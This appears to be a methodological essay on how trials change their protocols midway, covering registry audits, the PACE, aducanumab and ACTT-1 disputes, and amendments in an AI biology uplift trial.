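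| Part of the trial | Changes | In the final report | In the protocol | In the registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 225 | 76% | 70% | 35% |
| Outcomes | 190 | 74% | 70% | 33% |
| Analysis | 62 | 63% | 68% | 3% |
| Sample size | 26 | 77% | 58% | 38% |

Nearly half of the eligibility changes were clarifications, and investigators may reasonably leave some of those off a registry. But the percentages cover only changes that appear in at least one of the three documents, so they probably overstate disclosure. Only 24% of the changes had a stated reason in the documents. Common reasons were the advice of oversight committees, COVID-19, new clinical guidance, feedback from sites and poor recruitment.

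Other auditors compare a study's plan with the published paper. SPIRIT summarises such comparisons, which found differences in primary outcomes, sample size calculations, eligibility criteria, blinding and statistical analysis. It concludes that final reports rarely acknowledge these differences.

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They looked in each paper for the outcomes specified before the trial began, which they took from the protocol if one was public and from the registry entry otherwise. If a paper declared a change, they counted the outcome as correctly reported, so their results measure undisclosed changes.

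The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. The authors declared only about 14% of the new outcomes they added, leaving 365 undeclared, more than five per trial. Of the trials, 58 (87%) had at least one discrepancy. The share that omitted a planned primary outcome altogether, 19%, is more telling, because the 87% figure gives a missing secondary outcome the same weight as a missing primary one. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

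COMPare covered a small number of trials, but *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), a larger review of 89 audits, nearly all of medical research, also found that discrepancies are common. It estimates that between 29% and 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome, and between 50% and 75% in a secondary one. Rates in individual audits vary much more than these ranges, and the 95% prediction interval for the primary-outcome rate in a new audit is 10% to 68%.

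The review was meant to estimate undisclosed discrepancies but could not, because it found no information on disclosure in 57 of the 89 audits. In 35, it was unclear which version of the registration the auditors had used. An auditor who uses the latest version will miss a change if the investigators updated the registration before they published.

### Pre-registered studies in psychology

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article that earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017. The articles had 38 plans. The auditors set aside 11, either because they could not tell which document was the final plan or because the plan lacked basic details such as the statistical analysis. Two of the remaining 27 studies followed their plans completely, one disclosed all its deviations,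 and 24 had at least one deviation that the authors had not fully disclosed. The most common deviations concerned three parts of the plan:

| Part of the plan | No deviation | All deviations disclosed | Undisclosed deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Some deviations were trivial. One team, for example, recruited 81 children instead of 80 and said so. Other deviations could have affected the result. For example, 12 studies used exclusion rules that were not in their plans, and only four of those studies fully disclosed this.

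Researchers whose papers were assessed disputed some of these judgements. After hearing from them, Claesen and colleagues changed 14 of their 162 assessments, 11 of them from an undisclosed deviation to no deviation. Several researchers said that removing duplicate internet addresses was standard practice, so they had not thought it worth registering or reporting.

Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of preregistration in psychology*, compared 300 studies with their plans and found frequent undisclosed deviations, mainly in data collection, statistical models and exclusion criteria. Consistency between plan and paper did not differ over time, although Claesen and colleagues, whose audit was much smaller, had expected practice to improve as psychologists gained experience.

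In a second study, *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The two groups did not clearly differ in how often their results were significant or in effect size. The researchers concluded that preregistration did not appear to prevent p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. This evidence is indirect, and the preregistered studies had larger samples (an average of 960 people against 537), so their greater power could hide a fall in p-hacking.

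Hypotheses change too. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, an audit of sports science, found that more than two-thirds of preregistered articles reported hypotheses that were not in their plans. It cites a study of 459 registered psychology studies in which 52% left out a planned hypothesis and 57% added a new one. Peer reviewers seldom notice these changes. Another study it cites found that reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration for only 18% of 201 preregistered articles in the *PLOS* journals.

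Small audits of other fields give similar results. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers, or 28% of its sample, either followed their plans or disclosed every deviation. Claesen and colleagues cite an audit of 20 gambling studies in which 65% had undisclosed deviations.

### Why a mismatch is not evidence of misconduct

An auditor of the first invented trial would record one mismatch, because some participants in the paper would not meet the registered entry rule. The auditor could not tell from the registration and the paper whether the staff had seen pooled results or results by arm before changing the rule.

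Auditors also rarely establish whether a change altered the conclusion. Claesen and colleagues treated all deviations as equal and say their findings are not evidence of deliberate concealment. In medicine, Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review that found eight studies of whether outcome switching had affected statistical significance. The switching had favoured significant results in half the trials, and the reviewers thought this an underestimate because they often lacked the results for outcomes that investigators had measured but not published. This pattern cannot show what any particular team knew or intended.

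A high amendment rate is even weaker evidence about a sponsor's conduct. Applied Clinical Trials' *Shining a light on the inefficiencies in amendment implementation* reports that amended protocols had nearly 25% more endpoints and 16% more eligibility criteria than others, and involved more countries and sites. Sponsors of complicated trials will therefore tend to have more amendments than sponsors of simple ones, even if both are equally honest. Many amendments protect participants or correct mistakes, and filing them at least leaves a record.

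A low count of deviations can also mislead, because changes to a vague plan go unnoticed. Claesen and colleagues recorded no deviation when a plan was too vague for them to be sure, and the researchers who audited the gambling studies could not tell whether the plan had been followed for about 41% of the items they scored.

### What an audit of AI evaluations would need

The closest study in AI is *Frontier Lag* (2026), which audits how academic papers represent the capabilities of AI models. It does not track changes to those papers' protocols, but it discloses changes to its own. Its plan called for 60 human-checked papers in each of five fields, and four fields fell short of that number.

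A few AI research teams now publish records of protocol changes that an auditor could use. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four preregistered studies of a language model, lists each exception to its plan with the date, the reason and the outputs the team had seen by then. Medical audits usually lack information on what the researchers had seen. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) distinguishes amendments from deviations that the team discovered only afterwards, such as a leak check that was narrower than the registered one. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) reports that the team amended its plan three days after registering it. The listed deviations include dropping one of the models and cutting back a planned check by human annotators, and the team withdrew the claims that depended on that check.

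Such records are only useful if outsiders can verify them. *What Is This Memory Useful For?* (2026) ties its planned analyses to dated entries in a code repository, but readers cannot yet check the dates because the paper omits the entries' identifiers to keep its authors anonymous. Teams that volunteer this much detail are unlikely to be typical, so readers can't tell from their papers how often AI evaluations change.

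To calculate how often protocols change and how often teams disclose the changes, an auditor would need a list of every evaluation that developers and researchers had planned, including those they abandoned or never published. For each one, the auditor would need the original task suite, entry rules, pass mark and decision rule, every later version with its date, and a record of who had seen which results when each change was made. The final report would have to identify which versions of the plan and the model the team used. In medicine, trial registries supply some of this information. An auditor can't compare a company's report on a model with the original plan unless the company has published the plan or deposited it with someone independent.

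Comparing the plan and paper for each trial in COMPare took between one and seven hours. In *RegCheck*, Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) offer a free tool that finds the relevant passages in a plan and a paper, uses a language model to judge whether they agree, and shows the user the text behind each judgement. They are still evaluating it. A tool like this could make large audits practical, but it can only find differences between documents. In one study in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, the team tested the wrong program in 384 readings. Every automated check passed, because the checks confirmed only that the program was the same in every condition.

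## Medical trials that changed eligibility, outcomes or doses midway

An audit can show that a trial departed from its plan, but it seldom shows whether the departure changed the conclusion. Readers can check this for a few well-known medical trials whose results are available under both the original and the revised rules.

### PACE: an entry rule and a recovery threshold that overlapped

The PACE trial compared treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, a disabling illness of unknown cause. *Comparison of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise therapy* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2011) describes how 641 patients at six British clinics were randomly assigned to four arms. One arm was offered only specialist medical care, and each of the others added cognitive behaviour therapy (CBT), graded exercise therapy (GET) or adaptive pacing therapy, which taught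 patients to stay within their limits. Patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated both main outcomes, fatigue and physical function, themselves.

The PACE trial measured physical function on a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of 5, where higher scores are better. At first, patients could enter only if they scored 60 or less. Eleven months into the trial, the investigators raised this ceiling to 65 to increase recruitment. They reported this in 2011, but the entry criteria in *Protocol for the PACE trial* (White, Sharpe and colleagues, 2007) list only 65. Anyone who took the published protocol for the original plan would have missed the change.

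The protocol also defined recovery, a secondary outcome, and required a physical function score of at least 85. White, Goldsmith and colleagues (2013) lowered this threshold to 60 in *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial*. A patient who scored 65 was therefore ill enough to enter the trial but already met the recovery threshold for physical function. About 13% of participants met that threshold when they entered, according to Virology Blog's *No ‘Recovery’ in PACE Trial, New Analysis Finds*. Under the original entry ceiling of 60, only patients who scored exactly 60 could have done so.

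Physical function was one of four criteria, and the investigators relaxed the others too:

| Criterion | Protocol of 2007 | Paper of 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function | At least 85 out of 100 | At least 60 out of 100 |
| Fatigue | Worse than usual on at most 3 of 11 questions | At most 18 points out of 33 |
| Patient's rating of overall health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
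| Diagnosis | Meets none of three definitions of the illness | Does not meet the definition used for entry |

Both fatigue scores come from the same 11 questions. The protocol gave one point for each answer of "more than usual" or "much more than usual", while the later method gave each answer 0 to 3 points. A patient who answered "more than usual" to seven questions and "no more than usual" to four would score 7 under the first method, high enough to enter the trial, and 18 under the second, low enough for recovery.

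A *Letter to the editor* about the recovery paper pointed out that a patient could stop meeting the entry definition if their physical function score rose from 65 to 70. A patient who gained those 5 points and felt much better overall could therefore count as recovered, even if their fatigue answers had not changed.

White and colleagues justified the new threshold of 60 by saying that about half of working-age adults would fail a threshold of 85. They calculated it by subtracting one standard deviation (24) from the population average (84). For the new fatigue threshold, they used a newer and larger survey. Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues reply in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (2018) that the normal range is narrower when the very old and the chronically ill are excluded, and that 60 is close to the average score of patients with a milder class of heart failure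 (57). Their objection to the calculation seems right, because healthy people's scores cluster near 100, and subtracting a standard deviation from the average of such skewed data gives a poor lower limit.

Wilshire and colleagues recalculated recovery under nearly the original definition, using trial data released after a freedom of information request:

| Arm | Revised definition | Original definition, patients with data | Original definition, missing data counted as no recovery |
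|---|---|---|---|
| CBT | 22% | 8% | 7% |
| GET | 22% | 5% | 4% |
| Specialist care alone | 7% | 3% | 3% |

Both therapies beat specialist care under the revised definition (p ≤ 0.001), but the differences between the arms were not significant under the original one (p = 0.10 for patients with data and 0.14 for all patients). The claim that more than a fifth of patients recover with either therapy therefore depends entirely on the revised thresholds.

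The reanalysis does not rule out an effect of the therapies on recovery. With about 160 people per arm, a trial has less than a 40% chance of detecting a difference between recovery rates of 3% and 7%. In their reply, *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the investigators Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) say that the original thresholds were so high that few patients in any arm could meet them, and that recovery was still about twice as common with CBT and GET as in the other arms. That ratio is more accurate for CBT than for GET, and both ratios are imprecise because so few people recovered.

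Sharpe and colleagues also prefer the revised definition because its recovery rates are closer to those in earlier studies and to their clinical experience. White and colleagues had argued that a 7% recovery rate under specialist care supported the new thresholds because it matched the typical rate without treatment. These are weak reasons for choosing a threshold, because they depend on the results it produces.

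### What the PACE investigators knew when they changed the rules

White and colleagues say they changed the recovery thresholds before the analysis, but nobody has published the date of the change. The trial's main report had already used three of the new thresholds in 2011. In an analysis labelled post hoc, 30% of the CBT arm and 28% of the GET arm scored at least 60 on physical function and at most 18 on fatigue, compared with 15% under specialist care alone. More patients also rated their overall health "much better" or "very much better" with CBT or GET than with specialist care alone. If the investigators chose the recovery definition after that report, they already knew how the arms compared on three of its four criteria, even if they had not yet calculated recovery.

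The change to the main outcome is better documented. The protocol counted a patient as improved overall if fatigue and physical function each reached a set score or improved by 50%. The investigators replaced these thresholds with average scores. Walwyn, Potts and colleagues published the analysis plan in *A randomised trial of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise* (2013). The trial's steering committee had approved the plan in May 2010, about three months after data collection ended. Walwyn and colleagues say they wrote it without consulting the trial database, and that the statisticians did not know which arm was which.

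Replacing pass rates with averages is a recognised way to increase a trial's statistical power. Coskinas and colleagues mention a breast cancer trial, SNAC1, that, like PACE, made this change, switching from counting patients with lymphoedema to comparing average arm swelling. Blinding is less reassuring in PACE than in SNAC1 because PACE's three principal investigators helped to write the analysis plan and also led clinics in the trial, where patients and staff knew who was receiving which treatment. The investigators could have formed an impression of the results without opening the database, though no published evidence shows that this influenced the plan.

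On average scores, CBT and GET both beat specialist care on both outcomes, with all four p-values below 0.01. Under the protocol's definition, Wilshire and colleagues found that 20% of patients improved with CBT, 21% with GET and 10% with specialist care alone. The p-values for the two comparisons with specialist care were 0.015 and 0.010, so the verdict depends on how strictly the analyst corrects for testing several comparisons:

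| Comparisons corrected for | p-value needed | CBT (p = 0.015) | GET (p = 0.010) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, as listed in the protocol | 0.008 | Fails | Fails |
| 5, as in the 2010 analysis plan | 0.010 | Fails | Just passes |
| 2, as Sharpe and colleagues prefer | 0.025 | Passes | Passes |

Sharpe and colleagues call a correction for five or six comparisons excessive, but the investigators had corrected for five in their own 2011 report. The protocol listed six comparisons but did not specify how to correct for them, so both sides could choose a method after the results were known.

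The 2011 report also gave improvement rates under a much looser definition, a gain of 8 points on physical function and 2 on fatigue. By that measure, 59% improved with CBT, 61% with GET and 45% with specialist care. The looser definition was less favourable to the therapies in one respect. The protocol had proposed that a clinically important difference would be two to three times the improvement rate under specialist care. The therapies' rates were about 2 times that rate under the original definition, which just meets the standard, but only about 1.3 times under the looser one.

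The UK's Health Research Authority reviewed the PACE trial after a member of parliament raised concerns, and found that it had met the regulatory requirements of its day (Hawkes, 2019, *PACE chronic fatigue trial was properly conducted, says UK research watchdog*). The authority also said that debates about the significance of published results were outside its remit, so its finding does not settle which definition of recovery to use. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, trace the dispute to different views of a protocol, which they regard as a contract and say the investigators treat as a preliminary plan that can be improved.

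### Aducanumab: a dose amendment that later explained a failed trial

Unlike the PACE dispute, which is about the changed rules themselves, the dispute over aducanumab is about how its developer, Biogen, later used an amendment to explain a negative result. Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid plaques from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease.

Biogen ran two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with about 1,650 people in each. Patients received a placebo, a low dose or a high dose every four weeks. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis* gives the original high dose as 10 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 6 mg for carriers of a gene variant called ApoE4. The carriers' dose was lower because of concern about ARIA (swelling or small bleeds in the brain that show up on scans).

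*Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that the protocol changed twice during the EMERGE and ENGAGE trials. The first amendment let patients who had developed ARIA restart treatment and build up to their target dose. The second let carriers in the high-dose arm go up to 10 mg. Because the trials had enrolled patients at different rates, the amendments affected them unequally, and 29% of patients in EMERGE reached full dosing, compared with 22% in ENGAGE.

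In March 2019, Biogen stopped both trials of aducanumab, EMERGE and ENGAGE, after a planned analysis of their pooled data predicted that the drug would fail. Six months later, it announced that the prediction had been wrong and that the high dose had succeeded in EMERGE. The main outcome was a dementia rating from 0 to 18, on which higher is worse. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* reports that scores in EMERGE rose by 1.74 points with placebo and 1.35 with the high dose, so patients on the high dose declined 22% less. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined slightly more than those on placebo, as *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* notes. Because the trials stopped early, little more than half the patients completed either one.

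Supporters of approval used the amendments to explain this contradiction. If aducanumab works only at a high enough dose, ENGAGE may have failed because too few of its patients received one. *Evaluation of cognitive, functional, and behavioral effects observed in EMERGE* (2025) still makes a similar argument. It reports an average cumulative dose of 118.3 mg/kg in EMERGE and 109.1 mg/kg in ENGAGE, attributes the difference to the protocol update, and therefore analyses only EMERGE.

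Statistical reviewers at the FDA objected that ENGAGE was evidence against the drug, and that the dose explanation had emerged only after the results were known. The difference in dose also looks too small to explain the difference in results. EMERGE showed a benefit of 0.39 points, and some simple assumptions predict what ENGAGE should then have shown:

| If the benefit depends on | ENGAGE relative to EMERGE | Predicted benefit in ENGAGE |
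|---|---|---|
| Total dose received | 8% lower | 0.36 points |
| Amount of plaque removed | 16.5% lower | 0.33 points |
| Share of patients who reached full dosing | 22% against 29% | 0.30 points |

ENGAGE showed no benefit. Chance could account for much of the difference between the two trials, in which case the benefit in EMERGE may be partly luck. Alternatively, the drug might work only above some critical dose, but these trials were not designed to test that.

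Comparing fully dosed patients with the placebo arm could be misleading, because patients who stay on a full dose are those who tolerate the drug and keep attending. Analysts could instead compare the arms only among people who enrolled after the amendments. This would preserve the benefit of randomization, but the sample would be smaller and chosen after the overall results were known.

Setting ENGAGE aside also means accepting one positive trial, when regulators usually want two. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of a positive result in each trial, the chance of a positive result in both is about 0.06%. The chance in at least one is about 5%, roughly 80 times higher.

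The FDA approved aducanumab in 2021 through its accelerated pathway because it judged that removing plaque was reasonably likely to help patients. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm the benefit, so the dose explanation remains untested.

### ACTT-1: a new primary outcome within weeks of the start

Between February and April 2020, ACTT-1 tested the antiviral remdesivir against a placebo in 1,062 adults hospitalized with COVID-19. Neither patients nor their doctors knew who was receiving the drug.

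*Efficacy and harms of remdesivir for the treatment of COVID-19* describes three versions of the primary outcome. On 20 February, the registry entry specified patients' condition on day 15, measured on a seven-point severity scale. On 20 March, the investigators replaced this with an eight-point scale that split one group of hospital patients in two. Two days later, the trial's statisticians, who did not know which patients were in which arm, recommended using time to recovery within 28 days. Patients counted as recovered when they had left hospital or no longer needed medical care there.

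The investigators changed the outcome because doctors were learning from evidence outside the trial that COVID-19 often lasted longer than they had first thought, so a comparison on day 15 might come too early to show a benefit. The new outcome measures how quickly patients recover instead of how they are doing on a particular day, which is a somewhat different question.

Preliminary results appeared about five weeks after the recommendation. The median recovery time was 11 days with remdesivir and 15 days with placebo. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* reports a recovery rate 1.32 times as high with the drug (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.55). In the final analysis, the median times were 10 days with remdesivir and 15 with placebo.

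The investigators also reported the outcome they had replaced, which used an eight-point scale on day 15. *Remdesivir in COVID-19* reports that the odds of improvement on this scale were 1.5 times as high with remdesivir. The first version of the outcome used a seven-point scale, but it differed so little that it would probably have given a similar result. In a trial of this size, an odds ratio of 1.5 is more than three standard errors from no effect, so the trial would have favoured remdesivir without the final change.

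Neither outcome shows that remdesivir saves lives. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* reports that the death rate in the preliminary data was 30% lower with the drug, but the confidence interval ran from 53% lower to 4% higher.

### Why some changes were easier to accept

Two other trials, both examples in Coskinas and colleagues' paper, changed more than ACTT-1 did. The FIELD trial gave 9,795 people with type 2 diabetes either fenofibrate, a drug that alters blood fats, or a placebo. Its original primary outcome was death from coronary heart disease. The investigators found too few deaths in the pooled data to give the trial its planned power, so they broadened the outcome to any coronary event. Power in such a trial depends mainly on the number of events, so a very large sample can be too small if few people die.

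The change in FIELD was blinded, but the trial's own data prompted it, and Coskinas and colleagues' simulation of blinded changes did not cover that situation. The risk of bias seems small here because a pooled count of deaths gives little information about which arm they occurred in. The broader outcome changed the question, since a drug can prevent heart attacks without preventing deaths, but FIELD found no significant effect on that outcome.

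CO.17 tested cetuximab in people with advanced bowel cancer. Other studies then suggested that the drug works only in tumours without a K-ras mutation. The investigators divided their patients by K-ras status and found that the benefit was largely confined to those without the mutation. They had already published the trial's overall result, so the change was not blinded. The analysis is still more convincing than most late subgroup analyses, because K-ras status did not depend on which treatment a patient was assigned. The hypothesis also came from other studies, and the investigators were not free to try one gene after another until they found a difference.

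CO.17 suggests that blinding is not essential if the reason for a change is independent evidence that also determines the new rule. In PACE, new survey data gave the investigators a reason to reconsider the fatigue threshold, but did not require a lower standard on all four recovery criteria. In the aducanumab trials, the reason for discounting ENGAGE was its own result.

It also helps if investigators report results under the old rule. The ACTT-1 team did this, so readers could see that the change made little difference. In 2016, the PACE team posted its own analysis of improvement under the protocol's definition. This was five years after the main report and shortly after a ruling that the team must release the data. By then, many critics no longer trusted the investigators' account of why the rules had changed.

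These cases are a poor guide to how often changes mislead. About three-quarters of the protocols in the later Tufts study had a substantial amendment, and few of those trials became well known. Disputes tend to arise when a change determines a trial's conclusion and that conclusion matters to many people. Critics have little reason to investigate a change like FIELD's, which did not produce a significant result, even if the reasoning behind it was no better than in the disputed cases.

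Reanalysis also involves choices. Wilshire and colleagues knew the published results when they decided how to treat missing data and how many comparisons to correct for. They reported several versions of their analysis, so readers can check how much those decisions matter. They could not show why the PACE investigators lowered the recovery threshold to 60, but readers can reject the 22% recovery rate without knowing the reason.

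## An AI biology trial that amended its task thresholds

The first paper on the largest public laboratory trial of AI uplift discloses the trial's changes but gives no results under the original version of the threshold that changed most.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The team randomly assigned 77 to an arm with the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to an arm with the internet alone. Participants in both arms worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025, with objectives and equipment but no instructions.

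The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials: a preliminary exercise in measuring liquids, three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that does not cause disease) and a final measurement task. Each task had a numerical pass mark. The primary outcome was passing all three core tasks. In the AI arm, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet arm (6.6%) (one-sided p = 0.759).

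Participants knew their arm, but the investigators, analysts and nearly all the staff did not. Two coordinators who had no part in the design or analysis collected the samples and mixed those from both arms before anyone assessed them, which protects the scoring well. How well the arms were hidden from laboratory staff is less clear, because the two arms worked in separate spaces and the paper doesn't explain how the safety officers who watched them stayed unaware of which arm was which.

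### Changes to the gate and the DNA requirement

The trial changed in five ways:

| When | Change | Did it affect the primary outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Easier standard for moving on from the preliminary task | Indirectly, by opening the core tasks to more people |
| Before the first DNA sample | Required yield cut from 5 to 1 micrograms | Probably |
| 7 and 18 August | New AI models added to the AI arm | Yes, by changing the treatment |
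| During or after the trial, before unblinding | z-test replaced by Fisher's exact test | Yes |
| After the trial, before unblinding | Virus production threshold lowered fivefold | Yes |

Few participants initially passed the preliminary task, which they had to do before starting anything else. The team added an easier standard, allowing errors of up to 10% instead of 5%, and let participants who met it move on. Anyone who still hadn't met it on day 10 could move on too. When the team made this change, it had seen two days of results on a task that wasn't part of the primary outcome and no results on the core tasks.

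The change must have helped statistical power by letting more people attempt the task. By the end, 63 people in the AI arm and 59 in the internet arm had met the original 5% standard. Enforcing that standard could therefore have kept as many as 14 people in the AI arm and 17 in the internet arm from attempting the task at any point in the trial, although some of them might have met the standard if they had needed to keep trying.

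The change may also have slightly narrowed the gap between the arms. The AI arm passed the preliminary task sooner, after a median of about two days, compared with three in the other arm. If participants had been required to pass it before starting the core tasks, the AI arm would have had more time for those tasks. One day is a small part of the trial, so any resulting bias is probably small.

The second change carried even less risk because no one had submitted a sample yet, so there were no results to react to. The team cut the minimum amount of DNA required from 5 micrograms to 1 to match the capacity of the kits it supplied. Keeping the old minimum would have made the task partly a test of the kit and pushed success rates in both arms towards zero.

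Hong and colleagues mention the cut only for the task's intermediate milestone, a partial pass mark that they had also registered. They list the same 1 microgram for full success without comment. They probably lowered both, since it would make little sense for the milestone to require five times as much DNA as full success. If so, the change affected the primary outcome.

### New AI models during the trial

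One of the trial's senior authors, in a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counts four frontier model launches during the trial. Participants in the AI arm received two new models, GPT-5 from 7 August, for the last 12 of the 39 sessions, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August, for the last five.

The paper defines the treatment as access to three companies' frontier models, not to named versions, so the additions arguably followed the plan. They are also unlikely to raise the false positive rate. If no model makes any difference, adding another can't create an effect. The companies also chose the release dates without reference to the trial's results, and the random assignment stayed intact.

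The additions changed the estimand to the effect of a specific mixture, mostly older models with a newer one towards the end, that nobody outside the trial will ever use. The trial is also a weak test of the newer models. Suppose GPT-5 would have doubled the completion rate from 6% to 12% if people had used it from the first session, while the older models had no effect. If the benefit is proportional to the share of sessions in which people could use GPT-5, the AI arm's expected rate is just under 8%. A trial of this size would almost certainly fail to detect that increase.

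Comparing results before and after GPT-5 arrived on 7 August would not isolate the model's effect. By then participants had six weeks of practice, and those who had already passed a task could not improve their result on it. The comparison would also need accurate dates, but one caption in the paper places GPT-5's arrival in week 5, although 7 August fell in week 7.

Whether a model update creates a new treatment depends on the research question. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which discusses trials in schools, argues that it often does not, because functions such as feedback and practice may stay much the same when the underlying model changes. That is reasonable for a tutoring product, whose teaching purpose may outlast several models, but less reassuring in a safety evaluation, where the team wants to measure the model's capability. *Principles and Guidelines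 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists changes between model versions as a threat to applying a trial's findings later.

A team could instead freeze the models at the start. This would make the estimand clear, but the results might describe models that people had already stopped using. The team could also add an arm for each new model, which would require more participants. The METR post suggests running such trials about twice a year, or even running a continuous trial that recruits new participants as models appear. In a continuous trial, each group with AI would need a control group from the same period, because the kind of people who enrol and the help available on the internet would also change.

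### The switch to Fisher's exact test

Before participants started, the team registered a one-sided z-test for comparing two proportions. After the trial had begun but before unblinding, it registered a separate statistical analysis plan that specified a one-sided Fisher's exact test instead. Hong and colleagues describe no other difference between the two documents. They say they changed the test because the number of successes was low, so the team must have known that few people in the pooled sample were passing.

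The z-test relies on an approximation that becomes poor when successes are rare. Fisher's test calculates exactly how often random assignment would put at least as many of the successes in the AI arm. With nine completions in total, the two tests draw the line in different places:

| Test | Completions needed in the AI arm, out of 9 | Chance of this if AI makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| z-test | 7 | 8.7% |
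| Fisher's exact test | 8 | 1.8% |

The team was right to worry about the z-test, which would have given a false positive more than 5% of the time with these numbers. But Fisher's test is too conservative, and its lower power makes a null result more likely in a trial where such a result may be used to argue that a model is safe. The choice of test did not change the conclusion on the primary outcome, since the z-test would have given a p-value of about 0.64.

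The choice of test mattered more for growing cells, which 53 people (68.8%) did successfully in the AI arm and 42 (55.3%) in the internet arm. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.059, while the uncorrected z-test gives 0.042. If the original registration also applied the z-test to individual tasks, the switch to Fisher's test made a significant secondary result non-significant. The reason for the switch also doesn't apply to this task, because 95 people passed it.

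The lost significance deserves little weight, however. A z-test with the usual continuity correction also gives a p-value of 0.059, and the team tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

### The virus production threshold

The team made the final change after all the participants had finished. It lowered the concentration of virus required to pass the virus production task to a fifth of the original figure. It did this because it had supplied only small volumes of a necessary material, and it set the new threshold to match what its own staff could achieve.

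The rationale resembles the one for the DNA requirement, but the timing is much worse. All the samples existed by then, and the paper doesn't report whether the people who chose the new threshold had seen the pooled results. In their favour, they changed it because of the limits of the materials and based the new figure on the staff's performance. Testing the staff before the trial would have provided the same information without raising the question of whether they had seen the results.

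Because the team was still blinded, the change should not have raised the false positive rate. Fisher's exact test is a permutation test, and Posch and Proschan showed that such tests remain valid when a team lowers a threshold after seeing only pooled data. The estimated effect could still have grown or shrunk, depending on how many people in each arm fell between the old and new thresholds.

Hong and colleagues report no results at the original threshold, but their published counts limit what those results could be. Rescoring the same samples at the original, higher threshold could only remove passes, leaving at most 4 completions in the AI arm and 5 in the internet arm. The split most favourable to AI would be 4 against 0, for which Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.062. The original threshold therefore would not have produced a significant result in favour of AI on the primary outcome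 under the final test.

A significant result under both the original test and the original threshold is possible but unlikely. It would require all five people who completed the core tasks in the internet arm to fall below that threshold, and at least three of the four in the AI arm to stay above it.

The counts are much less informative about virus production as a separate outcome. At the lower threshold, 14 people passed in the AI arm and 9 in the internet arm (p = 0.192). The difference would have been significant if four of those nine, and nobody in the AI arm, had missed the original threshold, but the apparent advantage could have disappeared if those who missed it were mainly in the AI arm. Only scoring the original measurements at both thresholds can show whether the change affected this result.

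Ten people in each arm reached the task's intermediate milestone, so at least four people in the AI arm passed the full task without reaching a step that was supposed to be easier. The milestone measures something different from the final concentration, and the team lowered only the final threshold. The AI arm therefore had no advantage on the measure that stayed the same.

### Low success rates and lost power

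Hong and colleagues chose their sample size from simulated pass rates for each core task. They allowed for some correlation between tasks and arrived at 18.8% completion without AI and 40.4% with it. A one-sided z-test then needs about 75 people per arm for 90% power. The actual pass rates were far lower on two of the three tasks:

| Task | Planned, internet | Planned, AI | Observed, internet | Observed, AI |
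|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

According to the paper, cell growing went much better than anticipated, but the internet arm's success rate was close to the 53% assumed in the power calculation. The plan's predictions were wrong for the other two tasks. The largest predicted gain from AI was 27 percentage points, in DNA assembly, where the AI arm did slightly worse than the internet arm.

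This is the floor effect described earlier. The planned rates amount to an odds ratio of about 2.9. With the internet arm's actual completion rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues estimate 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3 and 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%). Even these figures look too high for the test they used, Fisher's exact test, for which a direct calculation gives about 57% and 23%.

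All three amendments to the tasks made passing easier, which counteracted this loss. The new test added to the loss, but the difference between the planned and actual pass rates caused most of it. The team could not have recruited more people once the problem became visible, because it had randomized everyone in a single batch. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials, and note that their pilot testing had made the procedures look easier than they were.

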